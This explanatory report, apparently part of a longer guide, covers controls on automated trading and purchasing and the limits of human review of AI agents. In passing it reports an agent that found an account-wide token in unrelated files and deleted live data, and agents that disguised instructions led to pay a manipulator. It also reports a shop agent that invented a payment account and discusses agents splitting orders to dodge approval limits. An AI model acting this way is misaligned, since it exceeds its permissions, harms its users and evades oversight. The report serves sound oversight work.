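A supervisor can measure a more useful rate at work by recording every run in which an agent could have reached live data, including those where nothing happened. The count of dangerous actions should include attempts that software blocked. If a hard limit blocked four attempts to delete live data in 2,000 such runs, the supervisor could estimate a rate of one attempt per 500 runs without losing the data.

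## Controlling orders that trading algorithms split and send

Financial firms let software carry out people's decisions long before AI agents existed. A person decides what to buy or sell, and a program works out how. The trades take effect at once, and the firm usually can't undo them. Regulators have investigated some of the worst failures in detail, so the evidence is much better than for deleted databases. The programs in these cases followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

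### Parent and child orders

An investor who tried to sell a million shares at once would push the price down and receive less for them. Brokers therefore use algorithms that split a large order into small ones. The whole order, which a client or trader approves, is called the parent order, and the pieces that the algorithm sends to the market are called child orders. For each child order, the algorithm may choose execution details such as the size, timing, price and exchange.

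The client may have very little to decide. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, the then head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, described the process to the Senate (Gensler, 2010). The client picks an algorithm from a drop-down menu and might set a time period, a maximum share of the market's trading and how much of the order other traders can see. The client then clicks "OK" and the algorithm starts sending orders.

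Whatever the settings, the child orders should never add up to more than the parent. Suppose the parent order is for Q shares, F shares have already traded and O shares are in child orders still waiting for a buyer or seller. The algorithm may send another child order of c shares only if

F + O + c ≤ Q

If a parent order is for 1,000 shares and each child order is for 100, the algorithm stops after ten trades. It has to know F to do this.

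### Knight Capital's missing share count

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made trades that cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a program called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

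1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but it left the code on its servers.
2. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched Power Peg on.
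4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a second person to do so.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 trades a second, or 19,000 per parent order. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

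Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails concerned other orders, meant for trading before the opening, but the same faulty installation caused them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even someone who read one might have been reassured to see that an abandoned function was disabled.

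Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

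Knight's technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, but the SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Such a check could have caught the fault using only the size of each parent order and the total of its child orders, without any information about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server.

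### The sell order of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within an hour. A joint report by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC gave one investor's order a central role in its account of the plunge. To protect its portfolio against a further fall, the investor, an asset manager, wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. It used an algorithm that was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute. The report found that the algorithm had no limits on price or time.

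*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, a 2013 paper on trading algorithms, gives the arithmetic behind such a target. To make up 9% of all trading, the algorithm has to sell 9 contracts for every 91 that other people trade. If they trade 9,100 contracts in a minute, it sells 900, and if they trade 91,000, it sells 9,000, regardless of the price.

Gensler explained that traders normally use such a cap to limit their effect on the price, because heavy trading usually means the market can absorb more. That afternoon, trading volume was ten times its recent average for the time of day, but few buyers wanted to hold what they bought. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gensler describing how high-frequency traders passed positions back and forth within seconds, which CFTC economists called "hot potato volume". CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked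 May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports the joint finding that the algorithm responded to this added volume by selling faster.

An order to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume is complete once the whole market has traded about 833,000 contracts. On 6 May that took roughly 20 minutes. If the market had traded at a tenth of that rate, the same settings would have taken more than three hours. Someone approving "sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume" could not tell whether the sale would take minutes or hours. A minimum duration would have limited how quickly the order could be completed, and a rule to pause after a sharp price fall would have stopped the algorithm from selling during one.

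### How much that order explains

CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the order's importance as soon as the joint report came out. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume (CME Group, 2010). It also said the investor made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but Gensler also testified that just over half of the sales came during the recovery.

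*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises another objection, from the market-data firm Nanex. According to Nanex, the algorithm never "took liquidity", meaning it offered contracts and waited for buyers instead of accepting the best available bid. Waiting for buyers usually puts less immediate pressure on the price.

The order's share of total volume may understate its importance, however, because that total counts the same contracts many times in hot-potato trading. Net sales avoid that problem. According to Gensler's figures, the ten largest net sellers together sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought between 2:30 and 2:45, when the market was falling. The investor sold a little under half of its 75,000 contracts during the fall, so it may have accounted for about half of those net sales, although the two periods do not match exactly.

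Traders normally keep prices in line across markets by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by the finance researcher Bart Zhou Yueshen, reports that this trading broke down before the steepest fall. The seller could then reach only the buyers in its own market. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Yueshen and Albert Menkveld, calls the evidence for the breakdown "suggestive" in its abstract. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that selling in that market cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and they describe the seller as a victim of the crash.

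In the simulations in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), the chance of a crash depended sharply on two settings, the interval between orders and the cap as a share of recent volume. For any given interval, a low enough cap almost eliminated crashes. But the paper starts from an account in which the real algorithm used orders that trade immediately, and Nanex disputes that account.

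The order probably added to the fall, but this evidence does not establish whether the market would have crashed without it. In 2015, US authorities also accused a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of manipulating the market. CME Group (2015) responded that its own analysis and the regulators' had found that the futures market did not cause the crash. Supervisors can learn from the order without knowing what caused the crash. If Yueshen and Menkveld are right, the algorithm kept selling at prices that cost its own client at least $98.6 million, and none of its settings required it to stop.

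A rule outside the investor's control interrupted the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have set off a cascade of automatic sales. Prices rose when trading resumed.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

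The trader did check the size of the order, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator of large banks, explains why the check failed. The trader looked at a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. Because the price feed was unavailable, the software used −1 as the price and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute", although other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

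A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading. One of the soft warnings was meant to flag any basket worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the software could not find the basket's value.

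| Control | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $2 billion on each stock | Hard | Helped to block $255 billion of the basket |
| Limit on the value of the whole basket | Hard | The London desk had none |
| Other warnings in the pop-up | Soft | The trader dismissed all 646 |
| Suspensions inside the trading algorithm | Automatic, but staff could lift them | Suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders, worth $163 billion |
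| Alerts about the size of 284 orders | Message to a monitoring desk | Nobody escalated them |

The $255 billion figure comes from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, which says the other $189 billion went to the algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority says $196 billion did. By either count, the hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, and the rest reached the algorithm despite the soft warnings.

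The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The 284 remaining orders averaged about $670 million each, which is very large for a single stock but well below the $2 billion limit. Citigroup later lowered that limit to $250 million. A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped every order, and the bank's New York desk had used one for about nine years.

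The algorithm seems to have worked as designed. It was supposed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in just under 14 minutes it sold only $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket, before the trader cancelled the order. This was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

The trader, rather than the monitoring staff, found the error while checking a colleague's entry on a different screen. Staff covering for absent colleagues received the 284 alerts and searched the newswires to find out why prices were moving. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

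### Where each order went wrong

The three cases need different checks because the mistake entered at a different point in each.

| Case | Fault | Parent order | Child orders | Check that fits the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Fault in the detail | Correct | Far exceeded the parent | Compare the total of the child orders with the parent |
| 6 May 2010 | Poorly chosen parameter | What the client intended | Followed the 9% target | Add a price or time condition |
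| Citigroup | Wrong instruction passed down | About 7,700 times too large | Followed the parent | Compare the parent with the desk's usual orders and the stock's normal trading |

Comparing outgoing with incoming orders would not have helped Citigroup, because the child orders added up to less than the parent. The order had to be compared with a figure the trader had not typed, such as the average number of shares traded in a day. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that a hard block based on that average could have prevented the incident. For the 2010 order, someone had to ask before the start how the 9% target would work in a falling market.

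### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The size limits must cover orders sent over a short period as well as individual orders, which matters when an algorithm sends many small ones. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

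The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm's controls complied with it. The SEC found that their assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so the assessment could not show that a control was missing.

Britain has similar rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires effective limits on trading systems, controls that prevent erroneous orders, full testing and proper monitoring. It fined Citigroup £33.9 million for breaking these and other rules, and the FCA fined it another £27.8 million. RTS 6, a set of technical standards that originated in EU law, also requires firms in Britain to test an algorithm against the exchange's system and in simulated markets, introduce it in a controlled way, and apply checks before and after each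 trade.

EU firms follow RTS 6 under the trading law MiFID II. The law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). A program that only decides which exchange receives an order does not count. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, clarified in February 2026 that trading still meets the definition when a human is involved, if an algorithm sets a parameter. An AI agent that chose the size or timing of an order would therefore seem to fall within the definition, even if a person had approved the plan.

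### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The FCA also praised firms that started a new algorithm on small pilot trades and examined those trades closely before letting it trade normally.

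The weaknesses mostly concerned people and testing. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked. Other firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions. Testing in a wider range might have exposed the 9% target. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two firms for attestations to make sure they corrected their shortcomings.

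ESMA's February briefing drew on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a follow-up to the 2022 crash in Nordic markets, which Citigroup's error set off. The briefing also covers outsourcing, testing and governance. ESMA (2026) says the briefing touches on AI because firms now use AI widely in algorithmic trading.

US brokers have guidance on AI agents but no separate rule. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, warns that an agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user meant to give, and that its many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human involvement, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA's existing supervision rules,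 however, apply to AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA found that its members most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, which is much less risky than placing orders.

### From fixed algorithms to AI agents

The comparison that Knight lacked would work for many agents. The retailer's agent read 200,000 customer records and wrote 198,600, and a program that compared the two totals would have found the gap without reading the migration script. The comparison should run outside the agent, and someone should get an alarm if the comparison stops running.

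In 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in its order-sending software that duplicated one elsewhere. A bug also switched off the check for duplicate child orders. The software then generated 1,066,493 child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff saw no alert because the disabled check should have raised it.

The people and programs that a limit restrains must also be unable to change it themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit in their pricing system about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required. They raised it in 31 of these cases. An agent with permission to edit its own settings could make such changes much faster.

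When a limit blocks one step, the steps that depend on it should stop too. In May 2018, Citigroup planned to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of the same stock at the same moment, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the market closed. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Similarly, if a limit prevents the retailer's agent from making a backup, the agent should not be able to delete the old table.

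Testing carries over less well to AI agents. A fixed algorithm normally responds the same way to the same data and settings, so a firm can learn a good deal by replaying a day of market stress. An agent may take different steps on two identical runs, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next run. Firms also need to decide which changes require new tests, which for an agent could include a new version of the model, a different prompt or an extra tool. The FCA found that some firms did not understand how suppliers had developed the algorithms the firms used, and a company that rents an AI model usually knows even less about how its supplier trained it.

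Trading orders are also measured in shares and dollars, which software can add up and cap at a total. A deleted table and a misdirected email have no common unit to add up. Limits on totals therefore work better for an agent's spending, or the number of records it changes, than for the quality of its decisions.

An agent may also look for a way around an obstacle. Knight's router could only send orders through the connections Knight gave it, whereas the PocketOS agent searched unrelated files and found a token for the whole account. A trading firm that gave an agent a limited order tool would have to put the same limit on every other route to the exchange.

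An agent might recognise that a $444 billion order was absurd and ask the trader about it, which Citigroup's fixed algorithm had no way to do. But *AM-Bench* found that agents seldom asked for clarification, so a firm shouldn't count on this. An agent could also repeat the trader's mistake if it checked the basket in the same faulty field and saw the same 58 million.

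## Checking what automated purchasing decides

A trading algorithm sells a product its client has already chosen, usually in a market with public prices. An agent that buys equipment may have to decide what to buy, from whom, and whether the company needs it. A person who approves only a budget leaves most of these choices to the agent.

### Stages that a budget leaves open

Suppose the retailer's warehouse manager approves £12,000 for 40 barcode scanners and asks an agent to buy them. The purchase goes through seven stages.

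| Stage | What the agent may still decide | What the approval settles |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether to look for spare scanners first | The number, 40 |
| Specification | Model, battery life, warranty | Only that they are barcode scanners |
| Supplier choice | Which sellers to compare and which to use | Nothing |
| Price | Whether to accept the first price or look for a lower one | An average of no more than £300 each |
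| Order | Delivery date, and whether to place one order or several | Nothing |
| Receipt | Who counts and tests the scanners | Nothing |
| Payment | When to pay, and into which account | A total of no more than £12,000 |

If the agent pays £290 for each scanner, it spends £11,600 and stays within the budget. The manager may be pleased with that, even if another shop sells the same scanner for £240.

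### Matching the order, receipt and invoice

The standard check on a purchase is a three-way match, which compares the order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, used a version of it in *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008). Its auditors compared the quantity, price and description on the invoice and shipping receipt with the original request. They also looked for a signature from someone other than the buyer confirming that the goods had arrived.

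If the retailer orders 40 scanners, the warehouse counts 38 and the invoice charges for 40, the match exposes the shortage and the retailer can withhold £580. But if the agent has chosen a supplier that charges £50 too much per scanner, the order and the invoice both show £290 each and the match passes. It also passes if 25 unused scanners are already in a storeroom. The match compares the delivery and the invoice with the order, so it can't detect the agent's mistakes in the order itself.

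### How listing order and labels affect the choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences which product an AI agent chooses. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They asked agents to pick a good product for a typical person.

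The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to the results. Each product j has a score U_j, and the agent picks it with probability

exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8))

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and price reduced the score by 1.623 × ln(price). A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore raise its price by a factor of about 2.1 (exp(1.224 / 1.623)) without losing sales.

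| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise that a move to the top row makes up for | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Price rise that an "Overall Pick" label makes up for | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Chance of selection with "Overall Pick", if 10% without it | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of selection with "Sponsored", if 10% without it | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The wording of product descriptions also affected sales. When a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points.

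The experiment had no human group, and people also favour products at the top of a page, so the results do not establish that agents choose worse than people. The prompt gave the agents no requirements. When the researchers specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost always followed it, so a precise specification protects the buyer on the points it covers.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also still affected their choices when they read a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Adding an instruction to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but they still showed some preference for certain positions.

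Newer models have since replaced all three, and these percentages may not apply to them. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top. A supervisor can easily repeat the basic test after each update by giving the agent the same eight offers in several orders. If the choice changes when only the order does, position is affecting it. Software can also shuffle the offers and remove the labels before the agent reads them. The agent might still choose the first offer more often, but suppliers could not pay for that position.

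### First offers and long lists

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied agents that negotiate with sellers. Their simulated market, built at Microsoft, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent for each. Customers wanted particular Mexican dishes or building services, along with extras such as outdoor seating. A customer's score for a purchase was

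U = V × F − P

where V is the value of getting everything requested, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If V is $22, a complete meal for $11 scores 11, and a $9 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −9. An invoice match would pass both.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepting the third. Taking the first offer does no harm when later ones are no better, so these rates don't measure what customers lost. But they suggest a supplier could win orders by replying quickly instead of offering a better price.

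Agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, so a manager who tells an agent to consider more suppliers may get no real comparison. It might be better to have software collect quotes until a deadline and then give them to the agent all at once, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

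The two studies found different effects of list position. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred some positions among the eight products in the mock shop, but showed almost no position preference among three identical businesses in search results. The lists differed in length and content, and in the simulated market the agents could question a business before paying it. Neither study shows which difference mattered, so a company should run the test on its own purchasing system.

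Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator.

### Agents that traded real goods

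In the first phase of *Project Vend*, a trial by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The cubes were what it had ordered, so matching the delivery to the order would have found no error. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

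The shop did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. It used newer models, and the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock. The agent could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic also found it very helpful to make the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer.

Adding an AI manager to approve financial decisions helped much less. The manager turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Both the manager and the shopkeeper supported a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic thinks the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the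 same model.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well agents bargain. Agents for 69 employees bought and sold the employees' belongings, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one counted for the real exchange of goods. In two of the versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

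As a buyer, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A manager who judges an agent's prices by whether they seem reasonable could easily miss a difference this size, and so needs an outside price for comparison.

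One AI agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It and the other agents had learned what people wanted from interviews of less than ten minutes and could not consult those people afterwards. A company can guard against duplicate purchases by having software check each order against a list of what the company already owns.

The evidence on purchasing agents used by companies is limited. Two of these studies were simulations, Project Deal involved colleagues' belongings, and many of Project Vend's customers were trying to trick the agent. None gives an error rate that a company could apply to its own purchasing.

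### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

When an organisation reviews its existing contracts, it decides again whether it needs what it buys. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review theirs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote an AI tool for the review at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. He had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version on his second day.

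The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged. The tool was a script that used older OpenAI models and couldn't cancel anything itself. ProPublica explained in an analysis of the prompts that the script worked in three steps.

1. The script cut each contract down to its first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details from this excerpt, including the contract's total value.
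3. The model read the same excerpt again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. The main tests were whether it directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do the work themselves.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page, and the script sometimes gave it an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in public databases, so the model didn't need to extract them. Counting how many contracts had each value would also have exposed the problem, because 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have the same value.

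Judging whether a contract was needed was harder. The tool flagged contracts for internet service because the model classed it as too far removed from patient care. For another contract, the model entered "not found" in every field but still flagged it, on the assumption that it covered administrative work. The contract actually covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The script could have sent any contract with missing details to a person instead of relying on the model's guess.

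The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times before cancelling or reducing a contract. He added that the VA would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes but said that VA staff later corrected the values and that no contract ended without human review.

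ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Officials made the final decisions and might have cancelled the same contracts without the tool, so this doesn't prove that it caused the cancellations. According to ProPublica, the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, but Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists. ProPublica also reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

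How much the human reviewers could catch depends on what they read and how long they had. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. ProPublica did not establish whether the same conditions applied to contracts the tool flagged.

### Splitting an order to stay below a limit

When only purchases above a certain amount need approval, a buyer can avoid approval by dividing one purchase into several smaller ones, which is called order splitting.

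Suppose the retailer's agent can place any order up to £2,500 without asking. It decides that the warehouse needs 25 label printers at £460 each, a total of £11,500, and places five orders of £2,300. Supplier A gets two orders on Monday and one on Tuesday, and supplier B gets one on Wednesday and one on Thursday. Whether software detects that the whole purchase exceeds the limit depends on which orders it adds together.

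| What the software adds up | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks each order alone | £2,300 | No alarm |
| Orders to the same supplier on the same day | £4,600 | Flags Monday's two orders |
| Orders to the same supplier in the same week | £6,900 | Flags all five, as two separate purchases |
| Orders for the same kind of item in the same week | £11,500 | Flags the whole purchase |

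The last check works best, but it relies on the software recognising that all five orders are for the same kind of item. The check should also cover every agent and account, since two agents could each buy half of the printers. If it runs before each order goes out, it stops the agent at the second order on Monday. It will raise some false alarms, because a warehouse may have good reason to buy packing tape every day. The agent may also have split the order for an innocent reason, such as the supplier having only five printers in stock. The retailer has still spent £11,500 without approval.

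GAO searched for split orders by looking for purchases that one cardholder made from one seller on the same day. In the year to June 2006, it found more than $600 million of these purchases that seemed intended to avoid the $2,500 threshold. In one case, an employee of the Department of Agriculture bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques, two for $25,000 and one for $7,811, because each cheque had a $25,000 limit. All of these buyers were people. The experiments with shopping agents did not test for order splitting, so they don't show how often agents do it.

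### How well people control purchases

GAO's audit also provides a human baseline, because it examined purchases that federal employees made directly from sellers with government purchase cards. The auditors drew a random sample of 96 from more than 16 million purchases worth over $50 each. Purchases above $2,500 made up 3% of transactions but 44% of the money spent, so the auditors drew a separate sample of 96 from those.

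| Share of purchases that failed | All over $50 | Over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No proper authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| No evidence that someone other than the buyer received the goods | 34% | 30% |
| Either or both | 41% | 48% |

A sample of this size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true figure for all purchases could plausibly be between 31% and 51%.

A purchase failed the test if the agency could not produce the evidence, so a failed purchase may still have been sensible. The General Services Administration, which runs the card programme, objected that GAO had failed items whether or not they were appropriate, and that not every small purchase needs prior approval and a second person to receive it. GAO replied that without authorisation nobody can be sure a purchase was for an official purpose. It also said that its audit could not measure the overall extent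 of fraud. A later GAO review, *Government Purchase Cards*, found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, although 22% of those it sampled lacked complete approval documents.

Even a recorded approval may be little evidence that anyone checked the purchase. A postmaster used his card to subscribe to two dating services for 15 months. The Postal Service authorised and paid every charge, even though they were the only ones on his monthly statements.

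An agent would probably do very well on GAO's authorisation test, because software can file a request and an approval for every order. That would not show that the agent had bought something useful at a fair price. The retailer could compare the agent with its human buyers by giving both the same purchasing list. Someone who doesn't know who made each choice could then check the prices against outside quotes and the items against what is already in the storeroom.

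## Reviewing every detail: what it catches and what it costs

Reviewers who inspect every execution detail before it takes effect can prevent harm. A reviewer who recognised what the PocketOS agent's volumeDelete instruction would do could have refused it, and the rental firms would have kept their bookings.

A full review also covers rare faults that a sample can miss. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 choices, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer who checks 500 at random will see one harmful choice on average, and has about a 36% chance of seeing none. A reviewer who checks all 10,000 will see all 20, but may not recognize that they are harmful.

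### Counting the faults that escape

The number of faults that get past a full review depends on the number of details (N), the share of them that are faulty (the defect rate, p) and the reviewer's chance of noticing a fault (the detection rate, d). On average,

escapes = N × p × (1 − d)

If 0.2% of 10,000 details are faulty, there are 20 faults. A reviewer who detects 90% of them misses 2, while one who detects 50% misses 10. At 30 seconds a detail, either review takes about 83 hours.

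A supervisor usually knows N and can estimate p from past work, but can't learn d from ordinary records. A reviewer who reads 100 harmless commands and approves them all leaves the same log as one who approves them unread. The Postal Service authorised every charge the postmaster made to a dating service, so its records showed a full review. A supervisor can measure d by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds.

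In the formula, doubling the number of details doubles the escapes only if the detection rate d stays the same. If the number of details doubles to 20,000 and the overloaded reviewer's detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, escapes rise from 2 to 20.

### Why people miss rare faults

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first studied it in 2005 in visual search experiments. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained a target, but 30% when one search in a hundred did.

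People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and training does not remove this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a tenth of searches or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

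That paper also describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It used bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly.

The misses happen partly because people stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most of the misses at 10% to wandering attention.

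A defect rate of 0.2% is lower than any prevalence in these experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, observe that targets also appear in well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks. But judging a command is a different task from finding an object in a picture, so a supervisor's miss rates may differ. A command that erases a disk may be easier to notice than a tumour, while a wrong server address may look ordinary.

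People also check a machine less once it has proved reliable, which is known as automation complacency. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not prevent it. They also found that it mainly occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Someone who supervises an agent while doing their own work has such competing tasks.

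### What people do with permission prompts

An agent that asks before every risky action gives its user the chance to review each one, but users accept nearly all of the requests. Anthropic first reported a 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%.

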